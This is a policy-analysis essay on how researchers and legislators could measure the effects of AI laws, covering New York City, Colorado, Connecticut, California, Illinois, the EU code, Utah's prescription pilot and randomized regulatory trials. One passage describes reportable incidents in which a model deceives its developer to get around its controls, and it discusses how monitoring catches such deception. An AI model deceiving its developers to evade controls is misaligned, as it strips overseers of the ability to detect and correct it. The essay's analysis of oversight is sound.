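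All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the review could find faulty audits but not missing ones, and it doesn't resolve the ambiguity that Wright and colleagues described. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any among the companies that published nothing. Wright and colleagues had thought the department lacked the power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

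The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly and to review audits more carefully, with help from the city's technology office. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, and the city has given it more money, more staff and a new research division. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies in November to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list the automated hiring tools they use.

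This could become a natural experiment on enforcement. If many more employers publish audits while the legal text stays the same, weak enforcement was probably part of the problem, although growing use of hiring software could also increase the number of published audits. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires the city to publish a study of how such tools affect employees.

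For now, New York's experience is most useful for judging whether officials can enforce such a law. Whether Colorado's replacement law applies also depends on how much a program influenced a decision, though it requires less influence than New York's law does. Colorado's attorney general may therefore have the same trouble telling exempt employers from those breaking the law.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

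A sudden ban gives researchers a much clearer date for comparing before and after. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that the company had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once and restored it four weeks later, after making changes.

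The ban was close to ideal for researchers because people had little time to prepare and users in other European countries still had access. The authority's decision also had nothing to do with how much work Italians were getting done, so there was no reason to expect that whatever prompted the ban would also change their output that week.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe, using records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. In the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, output there fell by about half relative to the other countries, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so some of the programmers probably kept using ChatGPT. The recovery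 therefore doesn't show that they could work just as well without it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and found that the ban's effect varied with experience. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Although the ban had a clear starting date, its estimated effect still depended on whose work the researchers counted and how they measured it.

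Neither version measured whether the ban protected personal data or kept children away from unsuitable material, which were the authority's concerns. To study those benefits, researchers would have needed counts of privacy violations or of children using ChatGPT, in Italy and elsewhere, before and during the ban. As with the GDPR, the harms were easier to study than the benefits, because GitHub already kept the records that showed a drop in code.

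Other governments can also learn little from the ban about permanent rules. It removed a product completely for four weeks, while most AI laws let companies keep selling if they meet certain conditions. The changes OpenAI made to return to Italy are more like what an ordinary regulation requires. They included a form that let people across the EU object to the use of their data for training. Comparing Italy with France after April 2023 would miss the form's effect, because people in both countries could use it.

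### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in May 2024. It covered software used in important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and loans. Businesses would have had to run risk management programmes, assess the software's impact every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

None of these duties took effect. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), industry opposed the law and Governor Jared Polis had reservations about it. Legislators tried to revise it, including at a special session in August 2025, but only delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 the developer xAI sued to block the law, and the U.S. Department of Justice joined the case. On 14 May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027.

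Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in early October that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit. xAI had sued over the old law, so it is unclear how far the suspension extends to the new one. The attorney general proposed detailed rules for the new law in August and scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October.

The old law offers evidence on only the last of the four things regulators might learn from a law, which is whether it can survive legal and political opposition. No employer had to obey it, so nobody can say whether it would have reduced discrimination, what it would have cost or whether officials could have enforced the duty of reasonable care.

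It is also hard to tell why Colorado's AI law didn't survive. The legislature replaced it five weeks after xAI sued, but legislators had been trying to rewrite it for much longer and might have replaced it that spring anyway. Oklahoma's ice law ended with a Supreme Court ruling that other states could read, whereas Colorado repealed its AI law before the courts had finally decided whether a state may impose such duties.

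The old law could also interfere with research on the new one. Some employers may have tested or replaced their software in 2025 to prepare for duties that never took effect. If this reduced unfair rejections, the figures from before the 2027 law will already include the improvement, and a before-and-after comparison will understate the two laws' combined effect.

### Connecticut's staggered start

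A Connecticut law may be easier to study because its duties begin at different times. Since 1 October 2026, employers that announce large layoffs have had to say whether AI or other new technology was a cause, according to Mills. Rules on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, begin on 1 January 2027. Employers must disclose more about automated hiring tools from 1 October 2027.

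This could let researchers separate the effects of some duties, which they can't do with California's frontier law. For example, they could look for a change in children's use of companion chatbots during the first nine months of 2027, before the hiring rules start. But with only one adopting state, they would have very little statistical power.

The layoff notices will be harder to use. Earlier notices from Connecticut didn't have to mention AI, so there is no baseline. Employers also decide for themselves whether AI caused a layoff. If a notice doesn't mention AI, researchers won't be able to tell whether AI played no part or the employer preferred not to admit it.

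## What laws on the most powerful AI models can and cannot show

A few companies build nearly all frontier models, and most of them offer the same model everywhere. They have to obey the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union at once, which makes it very hard to compare the laws' effects. The disasters these laws address are also so rare that detecting a difference in how often they happen could take centuries. Researchers could compare more ordinary things, such as how quickly developers report incidents, but a law can improve those without making models safer.

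### What each law requires

Two law firms described the Illinois law in nearly opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine said it used "the same core regulatory template" as the other two states' laws, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) said it added to "an emerging patchwork".

The texts mostly support the first view. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois act set the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. They list the same ten topics for a safety framework and define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways. They differ mainly in their deadlines and outside checks.

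In Europe, the AI Act sets broad duties, and a code of practice explains one way to fulfil them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can show they comply with the act by following the code.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one, from 2028 | Adopt one, follow it and notify the EU's AI Office |
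| Risk assessment | Publish a summary with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Complete a full assessment before release and report it to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate tier |
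| Outside check | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | Same as California | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside experts evaluate the model, with two exceptions |

European rules give companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. Companies have ten days to report a death and fifteen to report harm to health, rights, property or the environment. CSIS mistakenly groups Illinois with the states that usually allow 15 days, but the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed allows only 72 hours.

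The code is also more demanding than the state laws on risk. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signers decide in advance how much risk they would accept, and estimate when one of their models will reach a higher level of risk than any so far. If they find a model's risks unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again. The state laws require large developers to describe how they handle dangerous capabilities, but do not forbid them to release a dangerous model. An earlier version of New York's act would have forbidden this, according to CSIS.

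The outside checks in Illinois and Europe also examine different things. An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law and followed its own framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, summarises the European rule as requiring independent experts to assess the model itself for systemic risk. A company can skip this assessment if its model is comparably safe to an existing one, or if it can't find suitable experts after a reasonable effort. A developer could therefore do well in an Illinois audit even if its model is dangerous, or in a European evaluation even if it keeps poor records.

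### Why there is no California-only group

New York's act applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Starting in 2027, Illinois will require large developers that do any of these things there to register. A company that offers its chatbot to all Americans comes under all three state laws.

To measure the effect of the Illinois audits, a researcher would want to compare large developers that need an audit with large developers that only have to obey California's law, though there may be none in the second group. A company could in theory build a frontier model in California and use it only there, but it would be so unlike its competitors that the comparison would show little about audits.

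The laws start on different dates, but this helps researchers less than it did with gun laws, where one state could change its rules while its neighbour kept the old ones. Large developers that operate everywhere become subject to each new duty at about the same time. Researchers can study the industry as its rules get stricter, but its models will be changing too, which will make the effects of the rules hard to isolate.

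The shortest deadline can also make the others irrelevant. Suppose a developer discovers an incident on 1 March 2027. It has until 16 March to tell California, but only until 4 March to tell New York and Illinois. Once it has written the report, it has little reason to delay sending it to California. If California's officials received most reports within three days, the other states' laws would probably be the reason.

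### What a clean record proves

The experts who led the drafting of the European safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A developer-year is one developer operating for one year, so ten developers would take three years to accumulate 30 developer-years.

Suppose those years pass without a catastrophe. If each developer had a yearly risk *p* of causing one, the chance of no catastrophes would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, this record is consistent with a yearly risk of nearly 10%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, gives 3/30, or 10%. With ten developers, a 10% risk for each would mean an average of one catastrophe a year.

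A clean record is even less useful for telling whether a law has halved a smaller risk. If each developer has a 2% risk of catastrophe per year, there is a 55% chance of no catastrophe in 30 developer-years. If the risk is 1%, the chance is 74%. Someone who started out thinking the two risks equally likely should, after 30 developer-years without a catastrophe, put the chance of the lower one at only about 58%.

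To distinguish these risks reliably, a researcher could compare developers under two different rules. For 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the number of developer-years needed in each group is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 + 0.02) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,350

If 15 developers were split evenly between the two groups, this would take more than 300 years. The researcher would expect about 70 catastrophes in that time, 47 in the riskier group and 23 or 24 in the other, and governments would surely change their laws after the first.

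The formula assumes that each developer's risk stays constant and that catastrophes happen independently. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Criminals who find a way around one developer's safeguards may be able to use it against another's, and a safe year with 2026 models is weak evidence about the safety of 2029 models.

Regulators could still learn a lot from a single catastrophe if investigators could reconstruct it, as they did after Uber's self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg. They might find that a developer had ignored a warning from its auditor, or that nobody had tested for the fault. Either finding would be evidence of how a rule worked in that case, and regulators would not need to compare death counts to get it.

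Counting more frequent events would also reduce the data needed to a manageable amount. If developers under one rule averaged two security failures a year each and those under another averaged one, the same formula gives about 24 developer-years for each group. Eight developers in each group could provide that in three years. Regulators would still have to find two comparable groups and show that fewer small failures mean a lower risk of disaster.

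### Comparing one developer with another

Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million have to report incidents and publish basic facts about new models. Those above that threshold also need a safety framework, risk summaries and, in Illinois, an audit. Comparing developers just above and just below the threshold might show the combined effect of these extra duties.

Few companies are likely to have revenue near the threshold, and a fast-growing one may never have a year close to it. A company whose revenue doubles every year could go from $300 million in one calendar year to $600 million in the next. It would also gain staff, customers and probably a more capable model, any of which could affect its safety.

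The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations has similar problems. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above it, from only two developers, xAI and OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Newer models have probably increased the number above the threshold, but a company with models both above and below it is likely to use many of the same safety practices for all of them. The European duties for the riskiest models normally start at 10²⁵, so the models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would not be an unregulated comparison group either.

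Regulators could also compare companies that signed the European code with those that did not. By August 2026 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed, while Meta was not on the European Commission's list. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so a data set that recorded only whether each company had signed would misrepresent xAI.

Companies chose whether to sign the code, and those that already did most of what it requires gave up the least by signing. If signers turned out to be safer, they might have been safer even without the code. Non-signers must also obey the AI Act, so comparing them with signers would not show the effect of the act itself.

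Even if a lottery had decided who signed, there would be too few companies to show whether signing made a difference. With six signers and one non-signer, the non-signer would have the worst record by chance one time in seven. However bad that record was, the p-value would be about 0.14, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Comparing a developer with its own past

Comparing the same companies before and after SB 53 avoids confusing the law's effect with differences between companies, but the number publishing safety frameworks had little room to rise. The California Legislature noted in the law that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. In November 2025, shortly before the law took effect, the Future of Life Institute could find no public framework for three of the companies it reviewed. The law could add frameworks only at companies like these, and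 only if it covered them.

Researchers could instead compare what developers promise in their frameworks. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer. A developer that used to promise outside testing of every model might now promise to "consider" it. Such a change would be fairly easy to find, because large developers must publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

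Some cautious decisions made since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 were not due to the law. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, although CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled the company to hold it back. A simple before-and-after study might still attribute that decision to SB 53.

Reporting speed may be the best subject for a before-and-after study. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours to report the same kind of incident. California's officials could check whether the same companies report to them faster than in 2026 once the shorter deadlines apply elsewhere.

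To measure how quickly they learn of incidents, officials would need to count from the date of the incident. Suppose an incident happens on 1 March, and the developer notices it on 20 March and reports it on 22 March. The report meets every state's ordinary deadline, because the time limit starts when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. But officials have learned of the incident three weeks after it happened. Incident reports must include the date of the incident, so officials can calculate the whole delay.

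Outside researchers will see much less. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymised totals. California's first summary is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The first Illinois audits will start in 2028, and each developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

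### Whether better reports mean safer models

Outside groups have already graded developers' safety practices. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism. Project Midas graded companies on promises they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic got a B−, and other leading developers got a C or worse. SaferAI rated the risk management of companies that had published safety frameworks, and the best scored 34%.

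These grades suggest that publishing a framework is a poor sign of how well a company manages risk. They could serve as a rough baseline for later years if the groups keep the same methods. But a company can raise its grade by documenting what it already does, and CSIS cites no evidence that companies with better grades have fewer accidents.

Incident totals are also ambiguous because developers can report a model's deception only if they notice it. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model. The fourth, which may be the most common, is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

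Suppose one developer's models do this 10 times in a year and its monitoring catches 8 cases. Another developer's models do it 20 times and its monitoring catches 2. The second developer's models are more deceptive and its monitoring is worse, but it reports a quarter as many incidents. If a law led it to improve its monitoring, the number of incidents it reports could rise even if its models became less deceptive.

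Audit findings could mislead as well. An Illinois auditor has to describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, which include that a developer follow its own framework. The auditor may report a deviation if a developer promises ten safety tests and carries out nine, but could give a clean report to a competitor that promises three and carries out all three. The auditor also has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and this part of the report may show more about the developer's safety than the compliance finding does.

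Officials could still learn from the records by checking them against a more direct measure of the risk. For example, the same outside team could try to get dangerous help from each developer's models. If models from developers with good audits resisted no better than the rest, good audits would be weak evidence of safety. CSIS cites a warning from the 2026 International AI Safety Report that skilled attackers can often bypass current safeguards, and that it is uncertain how well many protections work in practice.

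### Testing the claim that states are laboratories

CSIS claimed that states are acting as laboratories, based on a comparison of nine frameworks. Six were state bills, and the others were the European code, the Seoul promises and a proposal by Anthropic. Nearly all included the same basic measures, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing risks. The report also traced provisions that legislators removed, such as New York's whistleblower protections.

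This history shows which provisions can become law. CSIS did not measure risk under any of the nine frameworks, so its work can't show whether the surviving provisions are the effective ones.

The similarity of the frameworks is also weak evidence that they work, because their nine points of agreement were not reached independently. CSIS attributes the similarity to the influence of many of the same people and companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported California's failed SB 1047 and then chaired a group that drafted part of the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead work on the code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor had commissioned. Large developers such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI commented on the rules in both places.

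CSIS also suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", after which bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly became more like it. Researchers running an experiment would normally keep the treatments different until they had some results. But the New York State Senate received the bill aligning its act with California's on 8 January 2026, a week after California's law took effect.

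CSIS does not claim that the laws have reduced risk. It calls the most widely accepted measures a minimum that interested parties could agree on, and doubts they are enough.

The best argument that regulators can learn from the first frontier laws is that these laws are meant to produce evidence for later ones. Brookings described California's approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence needed for future regulation. California's SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) called the country's first frontier AI safety law, gave a state government a regular source of confidential reports on incidents and internal risks. California's Department of Technology must review new evidence every year and recommend whether to update the law's main definitions. The agencies in New York and Illinois must include any changes they recommend to their states' laws in their yearly reports.

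States can also test whether a rule is practical. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have delayed its audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Illinois's audits will start in 2028. If developers there can find competent, independent auditors that year, California's legislators will know that they don't need to wait until 2030. If the audits are late or superficial, the longer delay will look sensible. Neither result would show that audits prevent catastrophes.

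This reply is a good argument for collecting evidence, but only part of it depends on states having different laws. A single national law could require the same incident reports and collect them in one place. The states' advantage is that California could act before Congress, and Illinois could then require the audits that California's legislature had dropped.

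## Controlled trials of regulation, and how to write AI rules that can be measured

Legislatures wrote most of the AI laws now in force without planning any comparison, so researchers have to look for one afterwards. A government can instead run a randomised trial, using a lottery to decide which companies come under a rule first. The lottery takes no account of how safe or well run a company is, so the companies chosen first should differ from the rest only by chance. If the two groups' records later differ by more than chance would explain, the rule is probably the cause. There are good examples of such trials from workplace safety and pollution control.

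### Safety inspections by lottery

The effect of workplace inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually go where accidents have happened. Those workplaces are more dangerous than others to begin with and, like Mill Street, would probably improve after a bad year even without an inspection.

California's workplace safety agency avoided both problems when it chose some of its inspections at random within dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces picked this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings, though a study of this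 size could miss a small one.

Both groups had to obey the same safety law, so the trial measured the effect of enforcing the law, not whether it was well designed. For AI, the closest equivalent would be for Colorado's attorney general to pick employers at random and inspect how they use hiring software. Comparing them with uninspected employers would show whether inspections change anything, even though one law covers the whole state.

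The California lottery also withheld very little protection, because the agency could not visit every workplace and some would have gone without an inspection however it chose. Withholding inspections is a more serious problem when officials already know which workplaces are the worst. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the same researchers' later trial of a federal programme for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. If inspectors had time to visit all of those workplaces, leaving some out for the sake of a study would be hard to defend.

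### Auditors who do not depend on the companies they audit

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years.

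The trial covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated the measurements at some plants during unannounced visits, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer rely on auditors to underreport their emissions.

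A regulator who had only the audit reports could have concluded that the reform failed. Suppose that before the reform, 60 of 100 plants break the limit and their auditors report 10. After the reform, 50 break it and the auditors report 45. Pollution has fallen, but reported violations have more than quadrupled. Duflo and colleagues avoided this mistake because their repeat measurements did not depend on the auditors.

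The reform changed several things at once, so the main comparison can't show whether the random assignment, the central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. A government that copied only the cheapest part might get a much smaller effect.

New York City's law on hiring software lets employers and software suppliers choose their own auditors, and the Comptroller's staff found potential problems with some auditors' independence. The city could assign auditors by lottery to half of the employers that publish audits. A second team could then repeat a sample of the calculations from both halves. Illinois has too few frontier developers for such a trial. It could still pay auditors from a common fund, but evidence that this works would have to come from elsewhere.

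### Sandboxes, where companies volunteer

In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test products under relaxed rules and a regulator's supervision. Companies apply to join and officials choose among the applicants, so sandboxes are not randomized trials, though people often call them experiments. A sandbox can show whether one carefully chosen company can run a product under close supervision without obvious harm, but a less careful company might do much worse with the same freedom.

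Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial firms in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering than firms that stayed out. But investors may have liked the same qualities that led the regulator to accept those firms. The amount of capital a firm raises also doesn't show whether it treated its customers well.

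#### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's AI office can relax state law for a company for one to three years. In January 2026 it agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The AI can't handle controlled drugs or change a patient's treatment. In the first phase, a doctor has to approve every renewal. In the second phase, the company will check 10% of cases, and in the third it will check a random sample.

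Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported the results of the first five months. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| | Only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Referred the patient to a doctor (28) | Doctor agreed | 19 |
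| | Doctor thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The claim that a doctor found 97% of the AI's recommended renewals appropriate comes from these results. But a second doctor reviewed a case only when the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the figure but never lower it. If both doctors had needed to approve each renewal, the figure would have been at most 91%.

The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The results have no comparison group, and doctors disagree with each other about renewals too, so 97% could be better or worse than an ordinary clinic would score.

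About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctors were still approving every renewal, so the safety record reflects the AI and the doctors together. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reported that doctors would review renewals for 250 patients. Even if none of those patients were seriously harmed, the risk could still be as high as 1.2%, or about one patient in 80, by the rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of cases.

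The office and the company also jointly changed which data to collect as the pilot went on. They sensibly started with safety and left economic and health outcomes for later. But a company that can renegotiate what it reports after seeing early results may drop a measure that makes it look bad.

Doctors objected to the pilot itself. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, but the board could have improved the design more easily before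 the pilot started.

Utah expanded the programme in October 2026 with three new pilots that could eventually lead to AI providing care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The state is also bringing in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

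Outside evaluators will learn more if they have a comparison group. Utah could offer a place in the trial to every patient who asks for a prescription renewal, then use a lottery to send half to the AI and half to an ordinary clinic. After six months, the evaluators could compare how many patients in each group had missed doses or gone to hospital. This wouldn't require any company to move or any other state to take part.

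#### Texas and the European Union

Texas's sandbox law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without the usual licence, and the state can't punish it for breaking a rule waived under the programme. The company must report every quarter on how the system performs, how it reduces risks and what users think of it. The department in charge reports to the legislature each year on the programme's performance and recommends changes to the law.

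The law doesn't say which performance figures to report, so two companies testing similar products could choose different ones. It requires no comparison with unassisted workers or with companies outside the sandbox. The department must also keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential, which may prevent outsiders from checking its conclusions.

There may be little to report yet on Texas's private-sector AI sandbox. The Department of Information Resources (DIR) is supposed to consult the Texas AI council in creating it, but Industry Insider's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* noted that appointments to the council were still pending. The article described a separate sandbox for the state's own agencies.

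The European Union's AI Act also requires member states to set up AI sandboxes. When a company finishes, the authority writes an exit report on the company's activities and what was learned. The public can see that report only if both the company and the authority agree. Companies with good results have more reason to agree, so the published reports could make the sandboxes look more successful than they are. Authorities must also publish yearly reports, which could correct this bias if they include the companies that failed or dropped out.

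### What Connecticut's layoff question would miss

A government can sometimes collect data by adding a question to a form companies already fill in. Federal law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of certain large layoffs and closures. Since October 2026, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) has required employers that file this notice to say whether the layoffs are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change".

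The question takes almost no effort to answer, and the state already knows who has to file. But it covers only part of what legislators want to know. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that it applies only to notices under the federal law. A firm with 60 workers that replaced half of them with software would not have to file. Nor would a large company that stopped hiring junior staff, or one that let people leave over two years without replacing them. These may be the more common ways that AI reduces employment.

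The wording also groups AI with every other technological change, so a warehouse that installs a conveyor belt and an insurer that replaces its claims staff with a chatbot could give the same answer.

New York's experience suggests an even bigger problem. Since March 2025 the state's layoff notice form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and employers who tick it must name the technology, according to the National Law Review. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) found that none of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in about a year had ticked the box. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all discussed adopting AI tools.

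This result is unlikely to be due to chance. If technology had contributed to the layoffs at just one company in twenty, the probability of finding none among 160 would be 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 1 in 3,700. Either such layoffs were very rare in New York, or companies were not admitting to them.

Companies say something different in public. In a December 2026 count of job cuts announced across the country, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas found that employers had blamed AI for 142,393 since January, or 21% of the total (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). This count isn't reliable either, since a company may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient rather than that its sales are falling. Both figures depend on employers' own explanations, which employers have different reasons to slant for a labour department and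 for shareholders. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

California will add a third version in July 2027. A law signed in September 2026 requires disclosure when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, and a quarterly summary of the statewide figures. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law does not change which employers have to give notice. An employer that laid off 200 people partly because of new software might answer yes in New York, where technology need only have contributed, and no in California, where it must have been a cause. Some of the difference between the states' totals would therefore come from the wording of their rules.

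Connecticut could learn more by surveying a random sample of employers every few months, whether or not they had laid anyone off. The state could ask which tasks they had given to AI and get the number of workers from payroll tax records. Researchers could then check whether employment fell more at companies that had adopted AI than at other companies, without relying on anyone's explanation for a layoff.

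The legislature seems to have seen the difficulty. The same act orders a University of Connecticut institute to study how the state could track job losses associated with AI and what data its agencies already collect. The institute's report is due on 1 January 2027, three months after employers began answering the question. If the study had come first, the institute could have improved the question's wording.

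### Choices that make a law easier to evaluate

The people who draft a law can make most of the later problems smaller.

| What the law does | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|
| Names the outcomes it is meant to change | Supporters and opponents pick whichever measure suits them after the results are in |
| Starts collecting data at least a year before the duties begin | Nobody knows what the situation was before the law |
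| Uses other states' definition of an incident, and counts use as well | Companies with more users, or better records, look more dangerous |
| Phases in its duties, with a lottery for who starts first | Companies or places with the rule differ from those without it |
| Orders audits of companies picked at random | Officials see only what companies choose to report |
| Varies one requirement at a time | Nobody can tell which duty had the effect |
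| Gives the evaluation to an independent body | The regulator or the company grades its own work |
| Sets a review date and says what each result will lead to | The law continues or ends regardless of the evidence |

The first three need no experiment and cost fairly little. They would also help researchers who later compare states by other methods. Federal crash reports lack mileage, and the equivalent figure for chatbots might be the number of conversations or monthly users.

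Regulators have to collect data from both the companies that the rule will cover and some that it won't. A state can't order companies elsewhere to keep records, but several states could agree on a common form for those records. This would be easier to negotiate than a common law, because a state could sign up without accepting any new safety duty.

#### Testing two duties at once

A state can test two requirements at once, instead of varying one at a time, if it combines them in the right way. For example, to learn whether outside audits and staff training each reduce mistakes in hiring software, it could randomly divide 200 employers into four groups of 50.

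| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 50 employers | 50 employers |
| Audit | 50 employers | 50 employers |

To measure the effect of audits, researchers compare the 100 employers in the bottom row with the 100 in the top row. Half the employers in each row have training, so training can't explain the difference. They measure the effect of training by comparing the columns, using the same 200 employers.

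The design is less suited to testing whether each duty works better when combined with the other. Estimating that extra effect as precisely as the effect of audits alone would take about four times as many employers.

#### A Connecticut pilot that comes close

The same Connecticut act sets up a pilot with several of these features. From July 2027, the state's consumer protection department will approve up to five outside organisations to check whether AI models meet safety standards. Each applicant must name the risks it will check, the level of risk it considers acceptable, the measures it will use and its target for each measure. The University of Connecticut institute will design the criteria for an evaluation, which the department must complete by the end of 2028. The pilot ends in June 2030.

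Few AI laws specify this much about measurement in advance, but the pilot still doesn't allow a fair comparison. Developers decide whether to take part, so a company with something to hide may stay away. The act also rewards those that join by letting them use their verification as evidence if someone sues them over an injury or damaged property. Each of the five organisations can propose its own measures, so a developer that scores well with one may be no safer than a developer that scores badly with another.

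The act also calls for recommendations without specifying what result would justify continuing the pilot. For example, it could have allowed an extension only if verified models failed an independent test at least a quarter less often than similar unverified ones. Without such a rule, supporters can describe almost any result as promising.

### Whether governments may experiment on companies

A lottery treats similar companies differently, and the ones that lose can fairly complain that they have to pay for compliance a year before their competitors do. But governments often treat companies differently with less justification. A developer just below Illinois's revenue threshold may be as dangerous as one just above it. A lottery at least gives each company the same chance of having to comply early, and a phased rule eventually covers them all.

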